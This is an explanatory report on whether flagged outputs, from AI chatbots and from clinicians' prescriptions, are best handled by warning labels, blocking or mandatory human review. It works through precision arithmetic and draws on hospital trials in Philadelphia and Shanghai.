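# Warning Labels, Blocking and Mandatory Human Review for Flagged AI Outputs

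## Three responses to a flagged output and how to compare them

Many organisations that provide AI systems to customers, patients or staff run a second check on the outputs. Another program or a person flags outputs that may be wrong, harmful or against a rule. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system, can then show the flagged output with a warning, block it, or hold it until a person approves it. Hospitals and social media companies used these responses on human work, such as prescriptions and posts, before chatbots were widely used, and much of the evidence on how well the responses work comes from those settings.

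People can ignore a warning, blocking removes good answers along with bad ones, and a human reviewer may be rushed or too ready to trust the machine. The choice among the three therefore depends on how often the flag is right, how much harm a bad output does compared with the value of a good one, and how people behave when they see a flag.

### Flags and flaggers

A *flag* is a mark that an item, such as a chatbot's reply, a doctor's order or a post, may be wrong, harmful or against a rule. The *flagger* is the software or person that sets the mark. A flag alone changes nothing for the user. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a typical automatic flagger, a model that reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen kinds of harmful content, along with a yes-or-no verdict. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not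 as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that a reply refusing a dangerous request can set off the flag because it discusses the danger.

The same flag can lead to different responses. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* describes a product that lets developers choose between "Annotate", which only marks the item, and "Annotate and block". For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, Microsoft offers only the blocking option.

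Timing also limits the choice. Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but OpenAI returns its scores only after the whole reply is complete. An operator who wants to block or review replies has to hold each one back until the check finishes.

### One reply, three outcomes

Suppose a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot late in the evening how much fever syrup to give a two-year-old. The chatbot replies with a dose, and a checking program flags the reply because it finds no match in the pharmacy's table. The dose may be wrong, but it could also be right if the table lists the syrup under another name.

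The pharmacy could use a *warning label*, a notice that leaves the flagged item visible and usable. The parent would see the dose with a line beneath it advising them to check the leaflet. A *warning overlay* is more forceful because it covers the reply until the parent chooses to see it. In both cases, the parent decides whether to use the answer. If the dose is wrong and the parent gives it anyway, the child suffers. If the dose is right, the parent takes a few minutes to check the leaflet or loses confidence in a correct answer.

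Under *output suppression*, or blocking, the system decides by a rule that the operator wrote in advance. The parent sees only a message to call a pharmacist. This prevents harm from a wrong dose, but if the dose was right, the parent of a feverish child is denied a correct answer. Withholding acceptable items in this way is called *over-blocking*. The operator may never learn that it happened, because the parent never saw the reply and so can't report that it was correct.

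Under *mandatory human review*, or sign-off, an item has no effect until a person approves it. Here the duty pharmacist reads the reply and releases, corrects or rejects it. The parent waits in every case. If the pharmacist approves a wrong dose, the child bears the harm and the pharmacist probably bears the blame. Elish calls a person in this position, who absorbs responsibility without real control, a "moral crumple zone", a phrase cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review.

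OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how sign-off works for an agent. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, the software records a request for approval instead of acting. It saves the state of the task and resumes from that point once someone approves or rejects the request. The operator must also decide what happens when nobody answers. For security work, OpenAI recommends that the system "fail closed", meaning an action does not go ahead without a timely review. A pharmacy with that rule and no pharmacist on duty at night would in effect block every flagged reply until morning.

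Human oversight can also be looser than requiring sign-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in the loop*, who approves each decision, from one *on the loop*, who monitors and handles exceptions, and one *over the loop*, who sets goals and looks at overall results. Mandatory review puts a human in the loop, at least for flagged items.

In hospitals, a *soft alert* is a warning that the clinician can dismiss before carrying on. A *hard stop* prevents the action, or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a required call to a pharmacist or medical specialist. An *override* means going ahead despite an alert.

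### How flags and people go wrong

A *false positive* is an acceptable item that the flagger marked anyway. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are bad. Both depend on the standard for "bad", and people can easily apply two standards without noticing. For example, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers against source documents. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim, and counted a flag as an apparent false positive if the answer had avoided that claim. People then reviewed 25 of these cases and found no real false positives. In 22 the grader had caught some other error, in two the researchers' label was wrong, and one was unclear.

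Besides affecting the items they wrongly flag, false positives lead people to stop checking flags. *Alert fatigue* is declining attention to alerts among people who see many of them, especially irrelevant ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The first is overload, where clinicians get too many alerts at once to sort the useful from the useless. The second is desensitisation, where clinicians respond less to a given alert as they grow used to it.

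The results supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one per visit, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance. Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time, though only six were suitable for that test. If overload is the main cause, a flagger's precision affects both how many people its warnings bother and how well they work, so the same label should prevent more harm when used sparingly.

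However, a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. One review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites a finding that clinicians override 49–96% of drug safety alerts, but Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are justified. A clinician who dismisses an alert quickly may still have read it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some described dismissing alerts automatically. Some also said that alerts they had overridden within moments were useful because they had prompted a thought.

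People are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not point out. A pharmacist makes an error of commission by approving a wrong dose because the reply reads well, and risks an error of omission by never looking at unflagged replies on the assumption that the checker would have caught anything serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

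### A worked example

An imaginary system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2%, or 200, are harmful. All the numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The flagger catches 90% of the harmful outputs, or 180, and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 acceptable outputs, or 490. In total it flags 670 outputs, of which 180 are harmful, so its precision is about 27%.

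A flagger can catch nine in ten harmful outputs and still be wrong about nearly three in four of the items it marks, because acceptable outputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. If only 0.2% of outputs were harmful, the same flagger would produce 18 true flags and 499 false ones, a precision of about 3.5%.

The assumed false positive rate of 5% is somewhat pessimistic for everyday use. *PGuard* (2026) tested a family of automatic checkers, which intercepted 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless text replies in real-world traffic. On two test sets designed to measure false blocks, the best of them averaged 4.2%. At a rate of 2.5%, the example would have 245 false positives and a precision of 42%.

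Suppose a label stops 30% of the flagged harm, a block stops all of it, and a reviewer stops 60%. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of the good items and spends two minutes on each item.

| Response | Harmful outputs stopped | Harmful outputs that get through | Good outputs withheld | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 200 | 0 | none |
| Label | 54 | 146 | 0 | none |
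| Block | 180 | 20 | 490 | none |
| Review | 108 | 92 | 49 | about 22 hours |

Review stops twice as much harm as labelling and withholds a tenth as many good outputs as blocking, but it takes about 22 hours of work and delays all 670 items. The 20 misses get through under every response because they were never flagged. Labels could make those misses more harmful through the *implied truth effect*, the tendency to believe unlabelled items more because other items carry labels.

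The label's zero in the last column is slightly too low, because readers spend time on warnings too. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took clinicians about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds each. At that pace, readers would spend a little under an hour in total on 670 labels.

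### Net benefit

The table leaves open whether stopping 180 harmful outputs is worth losing 490 good ones. To answer that, let p be the flagger's precision, H the harm that a bad output does and B the value of a good one. The net benefit per flagged item, compared with releasing the item as if nobody had flagged it, is:

- Label: a·p·H − d·(1−p)·B
- Block: p·H − (1−p)·B
- Review: r·p·H − f·(1−p)·B − c

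For the label, a is the share of harm it prevents, and d is the share of a good item's value that the warning destroys, for instance when a reader distrusts a correct answer. For review, r is the share of bad items the reviewer catches, f is the share of good items the reviewer rejects, and c is the cost of reviewing and waiting. In each formula, the first term is the harm avoided and the rest is the resulting loss.

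Blocking is better than release when p·H is greater than (1−p)·B, or equivalently when H/B is greater than (1−p)/p. In the example, (1−p)/p is 490/180, so blocking is better only if a bad output does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a good output does good. If 0.2% of outputs were harmful, this threshold would be almost 28.

Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to judge diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. The equivalent rule for blocking is to withhold an item when the chance that it is bad exceeds B/(B+H).

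*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* adds that a test is worth using only if it beats both treating nobody and treating everybody. For an AI operator, treating everybody means switching the system off. In the example, switching it off would prevent the 20 remaining harms but also lose the 9,310 good outputs that the flagger had let through, so it beats blocking only the flagged items if H is more than about 466 times B.

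Beating release does not make blocking the best choice. Assume further that a label destroys 5% of a good item's value (d = 0.05) and that reviewing an item costs a tenth of what a good output is worth (c = 0.1·B). The totals for all 670 flagged items, in units of B, are then:

| Response | H = B | H = 3B | H = 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 29.5 | 137.5 | 515.5 |
| Block | −310 | 50 | 1,310 |
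| Review | −8 | 208 | 964 |

The label is the best response when harm and value are equal, review is best when harm is three times the value, and the block is best when harm is ten times the value. Review becomes better than the label once harm exceeds about 1.7 times the value, and the block becomes better than review at about 5.2 times.

These crossing points depend on the assumptions, especially the reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 30% of bad items instead of 60% prevents exactly as much harm as the label, but rejects 49 good outputs and still needs 22 hours. Formulas for deciding when to use human review can hide this dependence. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) develops a content moderation rule that weighs the cost of an undetected language model mistake against the cost of human review, which it sets at about 0.64 of the cost of the mistake.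 The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error sent to them (r = 1).

Operators often have too few reviewers to check every flagged item, so they must choose which to check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by multiplying the chance that an answer is wrong by how readily someone could fix it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. The study compared this ranking with one based on risk alone, using 720 answers, half of them wrong, and enough capacity to review a fifth of the total. Both rankings left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, but after repairs, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected under the risk ranking and 72% under the paper's ranking. The study involved no human reviewers, counted only repairs that followed mechanically from the evidence, and gave no credit for rejecting a bad answer. The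 result matters most where reviewers correct outputs, since a repaired answer both avoids H and delivers something close to B.

The formulas simplify by using a single H for every bad item, although a real flagger marks both clumsy phrasing and dangerous doses. An operator can apply them separately to each kind of flag, and may end up labelling some outputs and blocking others. The formulas also add together losses that fall on different people. In the pharmacy example, H falls on the child, B on the parent and c on the company. A company that counts only its own expenses will find labels attractive whatever the value of H.

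### Flagged human work and flagged AI output

The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a machine made the flagged item, but the values of a, d, r and f may differ. This limits what we can learn about chatbots from prescriptions and posts.

An alert on a prescription prompts a doctor to reconsider a decision made after examining the patient, and the doctor often has good grounds to override the alert. Someone who reviews an AI output sees the AI's answer before forming a view. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on an AI's advice if they have to decide before they see it. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was wrong. The review also raises the possibility that fluent, confident text strengthens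 this bias towards the AI's answer, but found no study that had tested this directly. Reviewers of AI drafts may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than doctors who reconsider their own orders.

Readers also differ in what they know. A doctor can usually judge whether a drug warning applies to the patient. The parent in the pharmacy example asked the chatbot because they did not know the dose, so a label gives them a reason to doubt the answer but no way to correct it. Readers may also trust AI text less even without a warning. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not it was true. Adding a warning could prevent more harm from wrong answers but also cause readers to disregard more correct ones.

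Blocking also causes different harms in the two settings. A hard stop on a prescription can delay treatment that a doctor had good reason to order, and removing a post silences its author. A blocked chatbot reply has no human author, and the user can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere, so the loss is smaller than B suggests unless the chatbot was the only help available.

The findings on overload probably transfer better, because they concern the person reading the alerts, not the origin of the item. But volume differs, because doctors can write only so many prescriptions, whereas a language model's output can grow without any increase in staff. In Naito's model, the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the load grows by 30% a year, a team that starts with twice the capacity it needs and does not expand falls behind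 after about 2.6 years. Naito has not calibrated the model against real institutions. It applies to places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It excludes cases such as a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, where the number of patients limits the number of outputs.

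## A hospital trial of blocking a dangerous drug combination

In August 2006, two Philadelphia hospitals began blocking orders for a pair of drugs that can cause severe bleeding when taken together. The block applied to only half of the clinicians because it was part of a randomised trial, which Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2010. The block sharply reduced orders for the pair, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the trial ended early as a result. Clinicians wrote the orders and a fixed rule in the hospitals' ordering software flagged them, so no AI was involved.

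### The drugs and the block

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent dangerous clots. Too much of it causes bleeding, and the margin between too little and too much is narrow. Sulfamethoxazole, part of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (also known as Bactrim or Septra), is one of several drugs that can strengthen warfarin's effect. *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* lists brain haemorrhage and death among the risks of such combinations. Warfarin and this antibiotic were a good candidate for a block. Ordering systems warn about many drug pairs that rarely hurt anyone, but Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this pair was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

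According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the rule applied when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. The system then showed a pop-up window stating that it could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. The window also listed the permitted exceptions, according to slides from Strom's research centre, CCEB.

A clinician who still wanted the drug could either bypass the software and phone the pharmacist, or state in the order that the drug was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because it allowed these exceptions.

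When clinicians in the control group ordered the two drugs together, a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the interaction, as was usual at the hospitals. The trial therefore compared a block with a warning from a person, which is a tougher test than comparing a block with no intervention.

The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial. Its members thought the block was so obviously better that it would be wrong to leave half of the clinicians and their patients with phone calls. As a compromise, a monitoring board reviewed every case that triggered an alert and could stop the trial if patients were getting hurt.

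### What the block prevented

The researchers gave each of 1,981 clinicians a random number, sorted the list by number and assigned the first half to the block. They analysed 1,971 of them, nearly all doctors in training but including 99 nurse practitioners. These clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other. The rule triggered 437 alerts, and the researchers counted 342 of them as separate events.

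A response counted as desired if, within ten minutes of the alert, the clinician had not reordered the drug that triggered it. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the block group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). After statistical adjustment, the odds of an undesired response were about 88% lower with the block (95% confidence interval, roughly 67% to 95% lower). Clinicians in the block group reordered the drug within ten minutes after the other 83 alerts, and in 78 of those cases the drug was warfarin.

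The measure counts orders without accounting for what the patient needed, which is a serious weakness. A doctor who gave up on a necessary drug was scored as a success, just like one who dropped a dangerous combination. The ten-minute window may also understate the value of the phone calls, since a pharmacist could persuade a doctor later, or agree to keep both drugs and watch the patient closely.

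### How the block delayed treatment

Two patients in the block group waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that, in the warfarin cases, the drug was stopped inadvertently. The trial was planned for seven months but ended after about six, on 13 February 2007.

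The software found the drug pair and stopped the order, as its designers intended. Treatment failed at the next step, when the prescriber had to phone the pharmacist. Strom thought the prescribers had probably been distracted partway through and never called. In the control group the pharmacist phoned, so the doctor didn't have to remember to. With the block, a patient whose doctor forgot to call got no drug at all. Clinicians could enter an exception themselves only when the antibiotic was meant to prevent one kind of pneumonia, so a doctor who wanted it to treat an active infection had to phone.

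David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who wrote an editorial on the trial, was most concerned about the antibiotic delays. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for some serious infections, and Bates judged that going without it was riskier for these patients than its interaction with warfarin.

Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed. The CCEB slides describe "potential patient harm" from delayed access to life-sustaining therapy, while Strom told HealthExec that the block had "caused harm". The trial's abstract describes the delays as clinically important. The block clearly put the four patients at serious risk, but the evidence that it injured them is weak.

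At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts in the block group would have produced about 26 desired responses instead of 111, so the block prevented about 85 additional orders. It also caused four known delays in treatment, or one for every 21 orders prevented. By this rough calculation, the block did more good than harm if an average delay was less than 21 times as bad as an average prevented order. Bates judged the delays to be worse, but that judgement concerns particular patients and includes no ratio, so it does not settle the question. The monitors may also have missed some delays, and many of the 85 prevented orders might have caused no bleeding. The trial showed that clinicians obey a block far more often than a phone call, but it was too small to show which was safer overall.

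The hospitals went back to phone calls. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Even if the rule identified the pair perfectly, it could still block an order that was not a mistake. An AI operator has the same problem with a checker that reliably detects a topic, such as drug doses, but not whether the user needs the answer.

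Strom suggested that a simpler process for exceptions could reduce delays, and that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. Strom's example was a prescription of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Blocking that prescription does the patient little harm and prevents a grave one. Hospitals can also block only the most serious orders and use milder alerts for the rest, as one hospital in Shanghai does with a three-level system.

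### An alert that required an answer

The same team also tested a gentler measure. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, are another common danger for people on warfarin. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* explains that these painkillers make it harder for blood to clot, damage the lining of the stomach and gut, and increase the body's sensitivity to warfarin. It cites a large US study in which 24% of warfarin patients received such a painkiller within two years.

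Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about this combination. The control group saw the ordering system's standard passive alert, which they could ignore, while the other group saw a custom alert that they had to answer. The hypothesis, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, was that prescribers who had to pause and enter a reason for overriding the alert would order the combination significantly less often.

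Clinicians did not give the desired response more often to the custom alerts, which required an answer, than to the passive ones. Over about 16 months, they gave it to 25% of the custom alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). That range includes both a moderate benefit and a doubling of the odds, but the trial provides no evidence that requiring an answer helped.

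The two trials used different drugs and control groups, so comparing them gives only limited evidence that a block changes behaviour and a compulsory question does not. Clinicians in the painkiller trial heeded 28% of the passive alerts, about twice the share of desired responses that followed the pharmacists' calls in the antibiotic trial. Some of the difference between the trials' results may therefore come from how willing doctors were to give up each drug.

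### Hard stops in other hospitals

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (2018), by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, reviews 32 studies of hard stops. Between 79% and 88% of the studies found an improvement, depending on whether they measured clinicians' actions or the results. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* lists some of the gains, including fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic-type drug reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

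Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft alerts, which in this review required the clinician to enter a reason. The hard stop did better in three of them, including one on duplicate laboratory tests, where it saved significantly more money. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient, found no difference between the two, though both were better than no alert. None of the four compared how many patients suffered adverse events, so they left out harms like the delays in Philadelphia, and the review doesn't show whether hard stops are safer than soft ones.

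Some clinicians also found ways around the blocks. Ten studies reported on users' experience, and in three of them clinicians accepted the hard stops poorly:

- One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note. Recording did not increase, and doctors said they avoided the template.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block.
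- Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records.

These workarounds can be worse than an ordinary override. A doctor who dismisses a soft alert leaves a record that somebody saw the warning and went ahead. Entering a false value removes that warning and puts an error in the patient's record, which may mislead the next clinician. Hard stops were better accepted where hospitals involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints. In one study, the researchers attributed acceptance to how rarely the blocks occurred.

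### Do milder alerts work?

Alerts without a block look better in a larger body of evidence than they do in the painkiller trial. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, covers 69 studies, most of them about alerts that interrupt the clinician. Prescribing improved in 58 of the 69 studies (84%).

The results varied by type of alert. Alerts that steered doctors towards the hospital's approved list of drugs improved prescribing in eight of nine studies, and checks for doses outside the normal range did so in six of seven. Drug interaction alerts, the type used in both Philadelphia trials, did so in only five of ten. This is probably because a doctor can correct a dose or switch to a listed drug without abandoning the treatment, whereas following an interaction alert may mean giving up a drug the patient needs.

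Most of the favourable results also come from the weaker studies. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 studies without randomisation, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials. Only two of those trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join, a standard protection against bias. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

Only 11 of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients, and seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care. In the review, the antibiotic trial counts as a success for prescribing but a failure for patient outcomes, which is a good reason not to assume that better prescribing means better outcomes.

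### Why an override is not always an error

Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug alerts, a range that is often cited. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, by Poly, Islam and colleagues, reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%. It also collected judgements of whether the overrides were appropriate. In most of the studies that assessed this, pharmacists or doctors compared the clinicians' reasons with patients' charts and published guidelines.

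| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The most common reasons for overriding an alert were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Either can be a good reason. A doctor who prescribes warfarin with an interacting antibiotic and orders extra blood tests has overridden the alert but still acted on its warning. But overrides can be dangerous. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at adverse drug events linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in those events.

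The range for interaction alerts, from 0% to 95%, is so wide that a hospital can learn little about its own alerts from the published average. Differences between types of alert are more informative. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides over three years. Almost all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of alerts about kidney function or age were not. A hospital with these results could safely remove many allergy alerts, but removing the kidney alerts because doctors ignored them just as often would put patients at risk.

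Few researchers collect the data needed to distinguish doctors who have stopped paying attention from doctors who are rejecting bad alerts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 earlier reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would at least separate the two groups of doctors.

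Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a large Alabama hospital. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts look wrong. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it after a clinician recorded the allergy. If the hospital had turned these alerts into blocks, most of the blocks would have withheld a drug the patient had taken before.

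Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts without endangering patients, assuming that patients who had received a drug before had tolerated it. But the override rates give little reason to think that clinicians were judging each case. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expected the alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option. Most of the overrides may have been correct, but doctors who override nearly every alert will also override the rare important ones.

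## Reminders, warnings and blocks compared in a Shanghai hospital

The Philadelphia trials did not directly compare a block with a compulsory question. The Eye & ENT Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai uses reminders, warnings and blocks on its outpatient and emergency prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024, just under 5% of the total. Blocks stopped nearly every prescription they applied to, while reminders stopped almost none. But the hospital set the level of intervention by the type of problem, so the level alone does not explain the whole difference.

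Physicians wrote the prescriptions that the software flagged. The same team's earlier abstract, *Effectiveness of the prospective prescription review system for reducing irrational prescriptions*, called the software "artificial intelligence–based", but the published paper describes a system of rules drawn from drug package inserts, clinical guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions.

### The path of a flagged prescription

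The software checks each prescription after the physician enters it and before the patient pays. If the prescription breaks a rule, the next step depends on the level of that rule:

- After a reminder, the physician can issue the prescription unchanged.
- After a warning, the physician must either revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it.
- After a block, which the study calls the mandatory level, the physician must revise the prescription.

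Pharmacists take part only at the warning level. If no pharmacist is online, the physician can issue the prescription by giving a written reason. If one is online, the software forwards the prescription and the reason, and the pharmacist has 30 seconds to respond. The prescription goes through if the pharmacist approves it or does not answer in time. Letting it through without an answer is the opposite of the "fail closed" rule that OpenAI recommends for security work. If the pharmacist refuses, the physician can revise and resubmit the prescription, or override the refusal by documenting a reason.

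A physician who insists can therefore always get past a warning. This falls short of mandatory human review, because the pharmacist, if one is online, can only offer a second opinion.

### What each level stopped

Tang and colleagues counted a flagged prescription as intercepted if the hospital did not issue it.

| Level | Flagged | Intercepted | Share intercepted | Share of all interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
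| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% | 1.3% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% | 90.6% |
| Block | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% | 8.1% |

A block was nearly twice as likely as a warning to stop a prescription. But physicians received about 20 warnings for every block, so warnings accounted for about 91% of the stopped prescriptions.

Physicians revised 86% of the intercepted prescriptions, presumably to replace them with corrected versions, so most interceptions still led to a prescription. The paper does not report what happened to the patients with the other 5,869 prescriptions.

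The hospital also issued 106 prescriptions at the blocking level, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how. Pharmacists may have let them through. *Establishment, maintenance and application effect analysis of the prescription pre-review system* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at a hospital in Kunming, where a physician who has special grounds for a blocked prescription can explain them to a pharmacist, who can then lower the warning level. Or physicians may have revised some of the prescriptions without removing the problem. Across all three levels, the Shanghai hospital issued 15,410 flagged prescriptions that physicians had revised.

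According to the study, the share of acceptable prescriptions rose from 95.23% to 96.79%. The researchers calculated the lower figure from 2024 data, not from a period before the hospital had the software. They added the intercepted prescriptions back into that year's total, as if the hospital would otherwise have issued every one. Physicians and pharmacists would probably have caught some of them unaided, so the real gain is likely smaller.

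### Why the levels are hard to compare

The hospital mostly assigned warnings to problems with dose, frequency and quantity. It downgraded indication flags, which mark drugs that do not match the recorded diagnosis, to reminders. Indication flags, like drug interaction alerts, are harder to act on than dose flags, and they may be wrong. At Beijing Jishuitan Hospital, 71.5% of flagged orders concerned indications. *某院门急诊处方前置审核系统不合理医嘱拦截情况分析*, a study of that hospital's system, attributes this partly to false positives. Some of the Shanghai physicians who ignored reminders may therefore have been right to do so.

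The type of problem is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. In Shanghai, only 1.7% of the indication flags led to an interception. At Zhongshan People's Hospital in Guangdong, where pharmacists followed up flagged inpatient orders themselves, doctors changed 58.6% of the orders that pharmacists queried over a mismatch between drug and diagnosis (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *住院医嘱前置审方异步模式的构建与实践效果*). The comparison is rough because the Zhongshan pharmacists had probably discarded many false alarms first, but it suggests that doctors will often fix this kind of problem when a person raises it.

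The figure for blocks has a different weakness. If the software refuses to issue a prescription until the physician revises it, the interception rate will be high almost by definition. The earlier abstract reported that, after statistical adjustment, the odds of interception were 5,241 times as high for a block as for a reminder. The published analysis leaves out the level and other steps of the review process to avoid "tautology".

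Tang and colleagues also did not measure adverse drug events or hospital admissions, so their results don't establish whether the interceptions spared patients harm. They had no independent standard for judging whether the flags were right or how many bad prescriptions went unflagged. A block that delayed necessary treatment, as happened in Philadelphia, would count as a success, and so would a careless revision. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-prescription review system improves prescription safety, efficiency, and cost-effectiveness in pediatric outpatients*, warn that some physicians rely too heavily on the software's feedback and make superficial changes without working out what was wrong.

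### Approval by time-out

Pharmacists received 1,384 (1.12%) of the flagged prescriptions for review. The 30-second limit expired in 295 of these cases, about one in five. The hospital issued 221 of those 295 prescriptions, and the paper does not report why the other 74 were not issued.

Pharmacists answered in time in the remaining 1,089 cases. They approved 868 prescriptions and disapproved 220, and the study lists one more separately as refused. Physicians accepted 160 of the disapprovals, and the hospital did not issue 137 of those prescriptions. Physicians rejected the other 60 disapprovals, and the hospital issued 58 of those prescriptions. A pharmacist's disapproval therefore stopped a prescription mainly when the physician agreed with it.

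When pharmacists answered, they sided with the physician about 80% of the time, which is the study's best evidence on how often the flags were wrong. But a physician had already defended each of these cases in writing, so the share of all warnings that were correct was probably well above 20%. Some approvals may also reflect haste, since 30 seconds is very little time to check a patient's record.

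Physicians wrote reasons for 25,844 prescriptions, but pharmacists received only about one-nineteenth as many, probably because no pharmacist was online for most of the day. The study does not give the pharmacists' hours. China's national standard for prescription review, gov.cn's *医疗机构处方审核规范* (2018), is much stricter. It requires a pharmacist to check by hand the prescriptions that software flags, and to refuse to dispense those with serious errors. The hospital's figures cover only reviews inside the software, so pharmacists may have caught more problems when dispensing.

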